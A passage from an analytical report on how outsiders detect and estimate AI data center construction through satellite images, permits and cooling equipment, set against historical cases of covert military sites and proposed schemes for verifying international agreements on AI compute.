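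The analysts need sharper images to identify equipment, and they buy these from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. At 30 centimeters per pixel, they can count the fans on each cooling unit. The images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained image analyst. A single recent image can cost several thousand dollars.

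They count cooling units because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team tries to estimate power first because it can then estimate compute and cost from it. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

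IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. It is more than 1 but less than the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes this ratio is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. They used the model to estimate the towers' combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts three gallons a minute as 4,396 watts of cooling, which converts the permit figure to 211.7 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

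The permit shows only how much heat the towers can remove. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, that capacity could support 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building at the site. Some of the towers may be spares or cool more than one building. An observer who knew only the cooling capacity could have overestimated the computers' power more than twofold.

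### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 200 megawatts, the true figure should be between 143 and 280 megawatts four times out of five. An estimate based only on the cooling units' specifications could be off by a factor of two, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the owner runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But it had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so the errors at new sites may be larger.

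The factor of 1.4 limits how well an observer could compare two rivals. If the errors at two sites are independent, one estimate must be about 60 percent higher than the other for the observer to be 90 percent sure which site is larger. New Carlisle has about 10 percent more IT power than Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's figures. If both figures came from cooling alone, the observer could be only about 60 percent sure that New Carlisle was larger.

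The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first estimated that one building would use 1.5 gigawatts, based on its model for evaporative cooling towers. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat for their size. The analysts noticed the mistake because no building that size could plausibly use so much power, but they might have missed an error of 50 percent.

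Epoch AI looks for several kinds of evidence at each site. At Abilene, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some estimates came from direct reports of the site's power and others from its cooling equipment and chips. Air-quality permits list the number and size of backup generators, which often have enough capacity to run the whole site. At the largest AI data centers, though, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand, so counting generators would underestimate their power.

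Compute is harder to estimate than power. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute because they don't readily reveal the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that images can't show chips inside a building, but argues that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

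Estimates of power capacity have since become good enough to weaken part of Heim and Pilz's argument, although actual power use still varies. Epoch AI says data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. The objection about chips still holds because, unless a company reveals what it has installed, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. The first three buildings at Omaha have 79 megawatts of IT power each, but Epoch AI estimates that they hold the equivalent of about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100 chips because they opened at different times. An observer who knew the power exactly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could be wrong about compute by a factor of almost three.

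### What outsiders know at each stage

Some evidence is available before construction starts. In *Elon Musk's xAI Buys Building for Third Supersized Data Center*, Wayt reported a purchase near Memphis based on property records and a person with knowledge of the project. At Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis used the boundaries of xAI's land and figures from a power supplier to consider how the site might grow. Records like these can give an outsider more warning than the full build time, but the buyer may still change its mind.

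The table shows when different kinds of evidence became available. Except in the last row, the delay runs from the start of construction to the date when someone already watching the site could have seen the evidence.

| Evidence | Example | Detection delay | What an outsider then knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property records | xAI's third site near Memphis | None, because the purchase comes first | The buyer and the location |
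| Cleared land | Any site under regular watch | Days, or weeks if it is cloudy | Someone is building something large |
| Power plant application | Abilene | About 3 months | The builder and the planned on-site power |
| Foundations | Ajman, United Arab Emirates | Under 6 months | The floor area, and perhaps the layout of the racks |
| Chillers | Abilene | About 13 months | It is probably an AI data center, and roughly how much power it will have |
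| No further work on a finished building | Omaha, second building | About 5 months after the likely opening | The building is almost certainly running |

At Abilene, most of the useful warning came from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced Stargate about eight months after land clearing began, and Crusoe published figures for power and chips in its 2024 impact report.

The opening date is hard to establish because a finished building looks much the same whether or not its computers are running. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha's second building opened on November 19, 2024, eight months after its roof was complete. It did not record being confident of this until April 2025.

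Heat and exhaust can provide earlier evidence. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its satellites, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, can often detect a data center starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. The Federation of American Scientists, which doesn't sell thermal images, considers them a promising subject for further research.

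Satellites can detect the exhaust from a data center that runs on its own gas turbines. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports measurements of pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. They came from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that takes hourly readings over the contiguous United States. Each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so it can't distinguish the plant from the data center 1.5 kilometers away. But it can show that the plant is burning a lot of gas, while a photograph may show only that the turbines are there. The method wouldn't work for a site that takes its power from the grid.

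### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists compared companies' statements with images at two sites. One is a 100-megawatt data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman. A free Sentinel-2 satellite image from October 14, 2024, shows the site's outline and disturbed ground. Khazna announced the next day that it had broken ground.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What images show |
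|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing yet | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| October 2024 | Ground broken; operation by the third quarter of 2025 | Disturbed ground and the outline of the site |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished |
| August 2025 | No new claim in the comparison | Steel nearing completion at most |

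The April image was taken 18 days before Khazna's statement, so it doesn't quite disprove the statement. But images from late May and June show workers still laying what appear to be concrete slabs. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, a rival that relied on the first announcement would have put the data center's opening more than a year too early. The images showed that the announced opening date was unrealistic, though they didn't provide a new one.

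They would have been less useful for discovering the site. The construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the announcement, but could have belonged to almost any project, and there was a housing development nearby. The analyst also knew where to look when searching the archive afterward. The one-day lead in October is therefore based on when the evidence existed rather than when anyone would have noticed it.

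The study's other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs taken in March 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, show 35 gas turbines there. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for only 15 and later removed the extra ones. An October satellite image shows 12.

Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* gives a different account of the permits. County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need permits, and the county permitted 15 only in July 2025. If so, xAI had no permit for any of the turbines when the plane flew over. Floodlight also reports that the group's thermal images showed more than 30 of the turbines operating. The photographs and thermal images showed how many turbines there were and how many were running, but the dispute over whether xAI had broken the rules depended on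 documents and on how officials read them.

Colossus is also a test of estimates based on power equipment. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. Another substation looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which agreed with the utility's statement that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published total of 300. A rival could have learned more from the utility's public statements than from the cooling units.

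### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Most results so far are for sites that someone had already reported. Finding an unknown site is a much larger task, and the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to it.

Cost is part of the reason. At the lowest price of $15 per square kilometer, one set of sharp images of the contiguous United States would cost roughly $120 million, and a searcher would need new ones regularly. Free images cover the same area, but each pixel is larger than a 5.5-meter fan. A searcher could use the free images to look for cleared land and then buy sharp images of the most suspicious places, but many of those places would be warehouses, factories or housing.

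SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, says it has a computer vision model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, but the Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Without a public test of how many data centers such a model misses and how many warehouses it mistakes for them, outsiders can't tell how well automated detection works.

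Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. Those sites accounted for about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, coverage had risen to 46 percent. The database now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

Epoch AI deliberately leaves out many older and smaller sites and hasn't yet researched every site that others have reported, so its coverage figure doesn't measure the chance of detecting a new site. The missing 54 percent includes compute that anyone could find, compute spread across many small sites, and possibly some that its owners have hidden. Coverage tripled in about a year, which suggests that much of what was missing in 2025 was not well hidden.

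A developer could spread a gigawatt of compute over 50 sites of 20 megawatts each, although it would lose some of the advantages of having its chips together. Each site would blend in with ordinary data centers, and outsiders could not tell from a 20-megawatt load that a building was used for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably an undercount.

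SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* provides better evidence about late discovery. It reports that about 10 gigawatts of data center capacity came online by June 2026, and that 5.3 gigawatts of this came from projects added to SynMax's database after September 8, 2025. About half the capacity was therefore missing from the database less than ten months before the end of the period.

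If those projects took the usual 18 to 24 months to build, they had been under construction for at least eight months and were still missing from the database. Some may have been quick conversions or additions to existing sites, and the figures cover all data centers, not only those for AI. Local residents and suppliers may also have known about projects the database lacked. Judging by these figures, though, commercial trackers can miss a lot of visible construction.

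Conversions of existing buildings are especially easy to miss, because the developer doesn't have to clear land or put up a new shell. Colossus was built in a former appliance factory. According to Semafor's *Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* (2024), all 100,000 chips were running together in late September 2024 after less than six months of work, so work began in late March at the earliest.

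News of the plan came out on May 25, within about two months of that date. But AFP's *Musk plans largest-ever supercomputer for xAI startup* (2024) relays a report that Elon Musk wanted the computer running by fall 2025. Rivals who believed the report would have expected well over a year of warning but got four months. Khazna's early announcement gave an opening date that was too early, and this report gave one about a year too late, so outsiders who know of a project can still be badly wrong about when it will open.

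### Whether rivals watch one another

At least one competing data center company sent employees to observe Colossus from the air. The Information reports that they flew over the site several times in a propeller plane, taking photographs and videos, noting the gas turbines and looking for clues about the cooling. The Information based its account on a person with direct knowledge of the flight and on photographs it saw.

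A companion article describes the flight as one of the tactics OpenAI and other AI developers used to try to keep up with xAI. But the first article says only that the passengers worked for a data center competitor, which could be a company that builds sites for developers. Either way, the flight took place after xAI had converted the building and installed the servers. The passengers were trying to learn how xAI had worked so quickly, and they were too late to respond before the data center opened.

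The Information also reports that xAI's speed caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at OpenAI and other rivals and fueled a race to build larger data centers. If so, the rivals responded to a finished site rather than one under construction, which would count as a very long detection delay in the timing models. But the rivals might also have changed their plans because xAI had shown that such a large cluster could work, which they couldn't have learned from cleared land.

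Developers can also pay others to track data centers. SemiAnalysis says the clients of its *Datacenter Industry Model* include hyperscalers (companies with very large fleets of data centers) and chipmakers, which use the data "for competitive analysis and supply chain planning". The service draws on property records, power use, satellite images and documents obtained under freedom-of-information laws. It covered over 5,000 data centers in one description and more than 6,000 in a newer one.

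This is the seller's own account of its clients, but it is the most direct evidence that large companies routinely monitor each other's construction. It doesn't show how often they change their plans as a result. The newer description also mentions quarterly updates, so a client that relied on those alone could learn about a site up to three months after the analysts did. SynMax offers weekly images of 886 campuses, and Vantor (2026) offers monitoring that can flag sites where visible progress differs from reported progress.

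Rivals may get very different estimates of construction depending on which data service they use. Sightline Climate, whose data Bloomberg used, estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than that under construction at sites they were building themselves. SemiAnalysis sells a competing product, so it has an interest in disputing the lower figure. Still, the difference would have mattered to a developer trying to judge whether the market was heading for a shortage or a glut of compute.

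SynMax has tested its forecasts from September 2025 on 168 projects, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, that were expected to open by the end of June 2026.

| Reported opening date | Projects | Projects SynMax correctly identified as late | Share of capacity correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 11 | 99 percent |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 31 | 79 percent |

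These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the first row covers only 12 projects. Only 5.5 of the 11 gigawatts opened on time, so someone who predicted that every project would be late would have been right about half the capacity without looking at any images. SynMax did better than that in both rows, but its results look less impressive by comparison. The test provides little evidence about how soon SynMax finds new sites, because it covers only projects already in the database.

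### China and the Gulf

Construction should be as visible from space in China or the Gulf as in the United States. Epoch AI dated the land clearing at Huawei's Horinger site, and Epoch AI (2025) located and analyzed the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. Outsiders have less evidence of what a building is for and how large the site will become.

American observers get much of this information from local permits. Epoch AI notes that public access to permits varies especially widely outside the United States, and that without permits it has little idea of a site's future until buildings start to go up. Where permits aren't public, an outsider may have to wait until the cooling equipment appears or the company makes an announcement.

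The equipment can look different too. American substations are usually in the open, but Chinese ones often sit inside a rectangular building with only the cables showing. Some substations in the Emirates are also indoors, partly to protect them from the heat. An analyst who looks for an American-style substation could wrongly dismiss a real data center. The Federation of American Scientists drew its guide to visible features mainly from American sites and warns that fans and chillers vary between countries. Epoch AI made a mistake at Fairwater even though it had far more documents to check against there, which suggests that its cooling estimates should have wider error margins abroad.

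Gulf developers seek publicity, which partly makes up for the missing permits. Khazna announced its Ajman project and the project's capacity early, giving outsiders a location to watch, often under clear skies. Images of the site were useful mainly for correcting the project's schedule. In November 2025, the United States decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the Emirates, which is a clue to what the buildings may contain.

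Chinese sites are probably the larger gap. Pilz and Heim named missing Chinese facilities as one reason their worldwide count was too low. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage, but most sites in its database are still American. A low count for China could mean that the country has few large sites, that its compute is spread over many small ones, or that analysts haven't found its large sites yet.

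A government that wanted to hide a site could do much more to conceal it than the companies described here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images, including infrared ones, to choose suspicious places for inspectors to visit, but warns that a data center that was underwater or otherwise well concealed would be hard to find this way. Epoch AI's accuracy figures come from sites it had already found and could compare with other evidence, so they don't measure how often a deliberately hidden site would escape notice.

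## What secret military construction shows about detection

Governments have hidden nuclear plants and military sites from each other for decades, and many of the dates are now public. They give a rough idea of how long an owner can hide a large site from rivals.

Iran built plants at Natanz and Fordow to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the part that is useful as fuel for power stations. Enriching the uranium further can produce material for bombs. Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar that could have made plutonium for weapons. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke a 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

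| Site | Work began | Foreign governments knew | The public knew | Expected start of operation | Governments' warning | Public's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pilot plant | 2000 or 2001 | About late 2001 (suspected) | August 2002 | June 2003 | About 18 months | 10 months |
| Natanz, main plant | 2000 or 2001 | About late 2001 (suspected) | August 2002 | Early 2005 | About 3 years | About 2.5 years |
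| Fordow | Between 2002 and 2007 | "Several years" before September 2009 | September 2009 | 2011 | Several years | 15 to 27 months |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2005–06 (building), spring 2007 (reactor) | April 2008 | August 2007 | 1 to 2 years (building), a few months (reactor) | None |
| Krasnoyarsk | About 1981 | July 1983 | July 1983 | 1987 | About 4 years | About 4 years |

The two start dates for Natanz come from Carnegie Endowment (2003) and Iran Watch. Iran gave its planned dates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the agency's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records them. The pilot plant received its first uranium gas on schedule, on June 25, 2003. The main plant didn't start until February 2007, so the actual warning was about two years longer than the table shows.

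China also began building three missile silo fields in 2020 and 2021. They aren't in the table because there are no public dates for their completion or for when foreign intelligence services noticed them.

### Knowing where to look

American officials described the search for the Syrian reactor in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They had evidence from 2001 that North Korean nuclear organizations were working with senior Syrians, and by 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear. But they didn't know where the work was happening until 2005, when new information pointed to a region in eastern Syria. Analysts then searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates.

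By that time the building was complete on the outside, and nothing visible identified it as a reactor. Analysts concluded that it was one only in the spring of 2007, after the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building. They matched the doors, windows and holes in the walls in these photographs to the satellite images. Satellites had located the building, but analysts needed information about people and purchases to know where to search, and photographs from inside to identify it.

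The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build it. They believed it was for weapons, but even then only with low confidence, because they hadn't found the other parts of a weapons program.

American analysts had reportedly suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz since about late 2001, before an Iranian opposition group named the site in August 2002. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, cites a report that the analysts used satellite images and information about purchases, and had given the IAEA the coordinates by mid-2002. Lewis disputes the many accounts that credit the opposition group with the discovery. The group also got the site's purpose wrong. Lewis adds that the United States reportedly had an informant in the smuggling network of the Pakistani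 scientist A. Q. Khan.

The report relies on unnamed officials, who had reason to claim that Natanz hadn't surprised them. But it is plausible that purchases revealed Iran's program. Iran told inspectors that it had obtained about 2,000 centrifuge components from abroad between 1985 and 1997 (IAEA, 2003), so people outside the country knew about part of the program long before work at Natanz began.

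### Recognizing a familiar design

The Krasnoyarsk radar had a receiver building planned to be 86 meters high, yet American analysts didn't identify it until it was half built. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimates that work had been going on for two to two and a half years. The analysts had no image of the start of construction, so they inferred the date by comparing the site with similar radars whose construction they had followed from the beginning.

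They also inferred its purpose by comparing it with these radars. The antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet missile early-warning radars, while the radars that managed missile defenses around Moscow leaned at 25. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, and this one was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border.

The Soviet government said that the radar tracked objects in space. A Soviet official conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar broke the treaty. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that the foreign minister admitted this publicly only in October 1989. By then the two governments had disputed the building's purpose for six years, even though both could see it.

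Private analysts found the Chinese silos in commercial satellite images. They recognized the shelters over the holes because they had seen the same kind at a Chinese missile training area, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese ICBM Silos*. More than 100 of these shelters stood near Yumen, about three kilometers apart.

| Silo field | Work began | Public disclosure | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
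| Yumen | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 | 15 to 16 months |
| Hami | March 2021 | July 26, 2021 | Almost 5 months |
| Hanggin Banner | By mid-May 2021 | August 12, 2021 | About 3 months or more |

Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives the disclosure dates. Analysts may have found the later fields sooner because they knew what to look for. But most of the work at Yumen took place after February 2021, and the delay there was only about four months if counted from then. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee identified the Hanggin Banner field from free Sentinel-2 images, which Epoch AI also uses to follow data centers.

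China may not have tried to hide the silos. A newspaper report, *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, describes them as "clearly being built to be discovered" and suggests they could be a negotiating ploy. If so, the short delays are weak evidence of how quickly analysts would find a site a state wanted to hide.

### When governments keep a discovery secret

A government that finds a hidden site may not announce it. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials said they had known about Iran's Fordow site for several years. They had waited to accuse Iran until the site was undeniably an enrichment plant, because a site like this could have many uses early in construction. *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of American talking points, says the United States became more confident of the site's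 purpose only in 2009.

Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on September 21, 2009, four days before the American announcement. The officials said Iran did so because it had learned its secret was out. Inter Press Service suggests it was because Iran had become less afraid of an American attack. Outsiders can't easily check how early an intelligence service knew about a site, and officials have an interest in seeming well informed.

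The United States kept quiet about Al Kibar for a different reason. After Israel bombed the reactor on September 6, 2007, American officials feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate, so they waited more than seven months to disclose it. News of the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, came out almost as soon as American analysts identified it in July 1983. Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating* cites a newspaper column about the radar from July 27 of that year.

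The public was much less able to find such sites in the 1980s. A commercial satellite photograph of the radar appeared only in April 1987, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), almost four years after American intelligence found the radar. Private analysts found the silo fields within months of the main construction work, so a company or a small government can now learn about some sites without help from a large intelligence service.

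### The sites nobody found

This record includes only sites that somebody found, so its detection delays are probably shorter than those for all secret projects. Suppose that each secret site takes five years to build and has a constant chance of being discovered, with discovery taking five years on average. About 37 percent of sites would open before anyone noticed them, and those found during construction would have an average delay of 2.1 years. A researcher who studied only the sites found during construction would conclude that detection takes less than half as long as it does.

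Finding one secret site is also a reason to suspect others. After Iran declared Fordow, the IAEA wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) that the declaration reduced the agency's confidence that no other nuclear facilities were under construction. Iran replied that there were none.

The start date of construction may remain uncertain for years, even when the site is known. Iran told the IAEA that work on the Fordow plant began in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Brannan argued in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed* that the early work was for an ordinary military tunnel, one of many in Iran.

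*Iran's Nuclear Archive reveals Fordow was built originally to make weapon-grade uranium* (2019), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, dates the start of the enrichment project to as early as 2002, based on Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018. The project would then have gone publicly undetected for about seven years instead of two. The foundation favors a hard line on Iran, but the documents gave it evidence that earlier analysts didn't have.

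### When doubtful detection leads to attack

A government that discovers another country's project may attack to stop it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how the quality of detection affects this decision. In the model, a state can invest in new military power, and its rival can attack before the investment is complete. If the rival always sees the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from investing and there is no war. If the investment may go unnoticed, the state is tempted to finish it in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

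This simplified example uses invented numbers. A state loses 20 by building a weapon and gains 30 if it succeeds. The rival loses 100 if the weapon is finished. An attack always stops the project, but the rival loses 40 by attacking and its target loses another 20. The rival may spot a project in time to stop it, and it never sees one that doesn't exist.

A rival that finds no evidence attacks only if it thinks the chance of a hidden project is at least 40 percent. The state would build if it were sure the rival wouldn't attack, and the rival would attack if it were sure the state was building. So when detection is poor, the only equilibrium is for both to act unpredictably.

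| Chance of spotting a project in time | How often the state builds | How often the rival attacks | Share of attacks on a state with no project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | 33 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 percent | 43 percent | 23 percent | 49 percent |
| Over 20 percent | Never | Never | None |

When detection improves slightly, finding no evidence reassures the rival, so it attacks less often and the state builds a little more often. Once the chance of detection exceeds 20 percent, the state stops building and the rival has no reason to attack. This threshold is low because the weapon is worth only a little more than it costs. If the weapon were worth 100 to the state, the threshold would be two thirds.

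A rival that loses less by attacking will make more mistaken attacks. If an attack meant a loss of 10 for the rival instead of 40, it would be willing to attack when it saw only a 10 percent chance that the other state had a project. If it had no chance of detecting a project, nine out of ten attacks would hit a state that had none. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming. They apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

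In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe study how a conflict develops over time as one state works toward a nuclear weapon and a rival gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. The rival has more reason to attack when it believes the weapon is close, so early detection leaves time for other responses.

Extending the example shows the value of that time. Suppose the rival knows about the project and each year of talks has a 20 percent chance of ending it. If an attack still means a loss of 40, the rival should keep talking as long as the weapon has less than about a 12 percent chance of being finished within the year.

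Al Kibar was only months from operation when American officials confirmed its purpose. They considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force, but Israel decided to attack. Fordow was further from completion when the United States disclosed it, and inspectors entered the plant a month later. The United States bombed it in 2025. Late detection therefore makes an attack more likely if there is still time to stop the project, but may make one less likely if the weapon is finished.

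### How data centers compare

A large data center is harder to hide than most of these sites. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site covers 215 acres, about nine times the area that Iran Watch's *Fact Sheet* gives for Natanz. The 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow probably need at most about a megawatt of electricity, roughly a thousandth of what a gigawatt data center can draw.

A large data center also needs many more suppliers than the Syrian and Iranian nuclear projects did. Syria relied mainly on North Korea, and Iran could buy centrifuge parts in small numbers through intermediaries. A gigawatt site needs hundreds of thousands of chips, turbines, transformers and a large construction crew, so many people outside the project will know something about it. But companies buy these things every day for ordinary data centers, whereas an Iranian order for centrifuge parts is suspicious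 in itself.

The purpose of a data center may be harder to establish than that of a plutonium reactor, because very few civilian buildings contain such a reactor, while thousands of data centers serve ordinary customers. Analysts who identified an AI data center couldn't tell from the outside whether a company was using the chips to answer customers' questions or a government was using them for a secret military project.

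A government also has less reason to attack a rival's data center if the advantage it gives the rival is brief. In an earlier model, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe find that the spread of a military technology is more likely to cause war when the resulting shift in power is large, likely and lasting. In 2025 and early 2026, the largest AI site rarely kept its lead for more than a few months. A government might still fear a lasting shift if it expected the models trained at such a site to help build better ones.

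The greatest difference between data centers and these military sites is how fast they are built. Al Kibar took about six years to build, and the Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken about as long. The four data centers in the first section took 8 to 20 months to begin operating. If observers had taken as long to notice them as they took to notice the radar, all four would already have been running. If observers had noticed them as quickly as analysts found the Hami silos, they would have had 11 months' warning at Abilene but only three at Colossus 2.

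## Monitoring the expansion of compute

A developer can plan with only a rough idea of when a rival's data center will open. A government that has promised to limit its compute needs firmer evidence, because it could fall behind if another country secretly breaks the same promise. It has to find any sites the other country hasn't reported, and may also have to check how the reported ones are being used.

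*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes a scheme in which each country would confidentially declare the AI compute it owns and how it uses it. The other country or an international agency would then check that the declared uses follow the rules and that the declarations are complete. A declaration might leave out some of the work done at a known data center, or a whole data center. The scheme is only as strong as its weakest check, since a country that wanted to break the rules would do so where others were least likely to notice.

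Satellite images and building permits are mainly useful for finding unknown data centers. They reveal little about how a known site uses its chips. The working paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, but suggests a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. The largest American sites in late 2026 would probably exceed even that threshold.

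### What each kind of evidence adds

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long various verification methods would take to get ready. The table arranges some of these methods by the stage of a build-out at which they help most.

| Stage | Evidence | What it adds | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of chips and equipment | Under 1 year |
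| Construction | Ordinary satellite images | The location of a site and its progress | Under 1 year |
| Delivery of chips | A register of chips and their owners | Who has the chips, and where | Under 1 year |
| After delivery | Inspectors who count chips | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
| After delivery | Chips that report their own location | A rough position without a visit | 2 to 4 years |
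| Operation | Infrared satellite images | Whether the site is running | Under 1 year |
| Operation | Sensors that measure power or network traffic | Clues to what the chips are doing | 1 to 3 years |
| Any stage | Informants and interviews with staff | The owner, the purpose and unknown projects | Under 1 year |

These times are rough estimates from November 2024, and they assume governments want the system to work. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once, but only if a country let them in. A chip register would also be missing many chips at first, because millions of AI chips already existed and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

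The Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as one of several ways to verify compliance with future AI agreements. Its study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones often occupy ordinary buildings or city blocks and lack clear visual signs. Images are therefore most useful for finding the large sites that matter most to a count of compute, but they are of little use for confirming that no other sites exist.

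Inspectors can learn more if they visit during construction. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants this way, partly to make sure they have no hidden rooms, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same at data centers. Once the chips are in place, inspectors need to check only a sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but 1 percent of them are somewhere else. If inspectors look for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 0.1 percent were missing, they would need to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. These sample sizes would be almost the same for a larger site. Sampling works only if each chip has an identity that nobody can copy.

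Power data can show whether a site has more chips than it declared. An inspector calculates how much electricity the declared chips should use and compares that with the actual amount. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers. Power use also varies with how busy the chips are, so a moderate difference may be normal.

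### Six layers of verification

The RAND paper uses images, supplier records and inspections for undeclared sites only to supplement its main system, because a determined government could get around each of them. They still help, since hiding a site from one kind of observer usually means involving more contractors, any of whom might reveal it. The main system consists of six other methods, which the paper calls layers. A complete version of any one layer could, in principle, verify an agreement by itself.

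Three of the layers are technical:

- security features inside the AI chips that record what they do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure a chip's activity from outside, for instance by its power use

None of these was ready in 2025. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips, and a flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair. Replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. External devices avoid some of that expense, but precise checks might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip.

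Little money was going into this research compared with the cost of data centers, which is about $38 billion per gigawatt of capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one approach to securing chips and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a broader group of methods.

The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could use these soonest, because none of them needs new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a project. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

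If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did. With 50 people, the chance would be 39 percent. Real employees don't decide independently, and a government could choose loyal ones for a secret project, so these figures are probably too high. But they show why automation could weaken monitoring that relies on employees to report violations, since fewer people will know what a company is doing if AI systems do more of the research.

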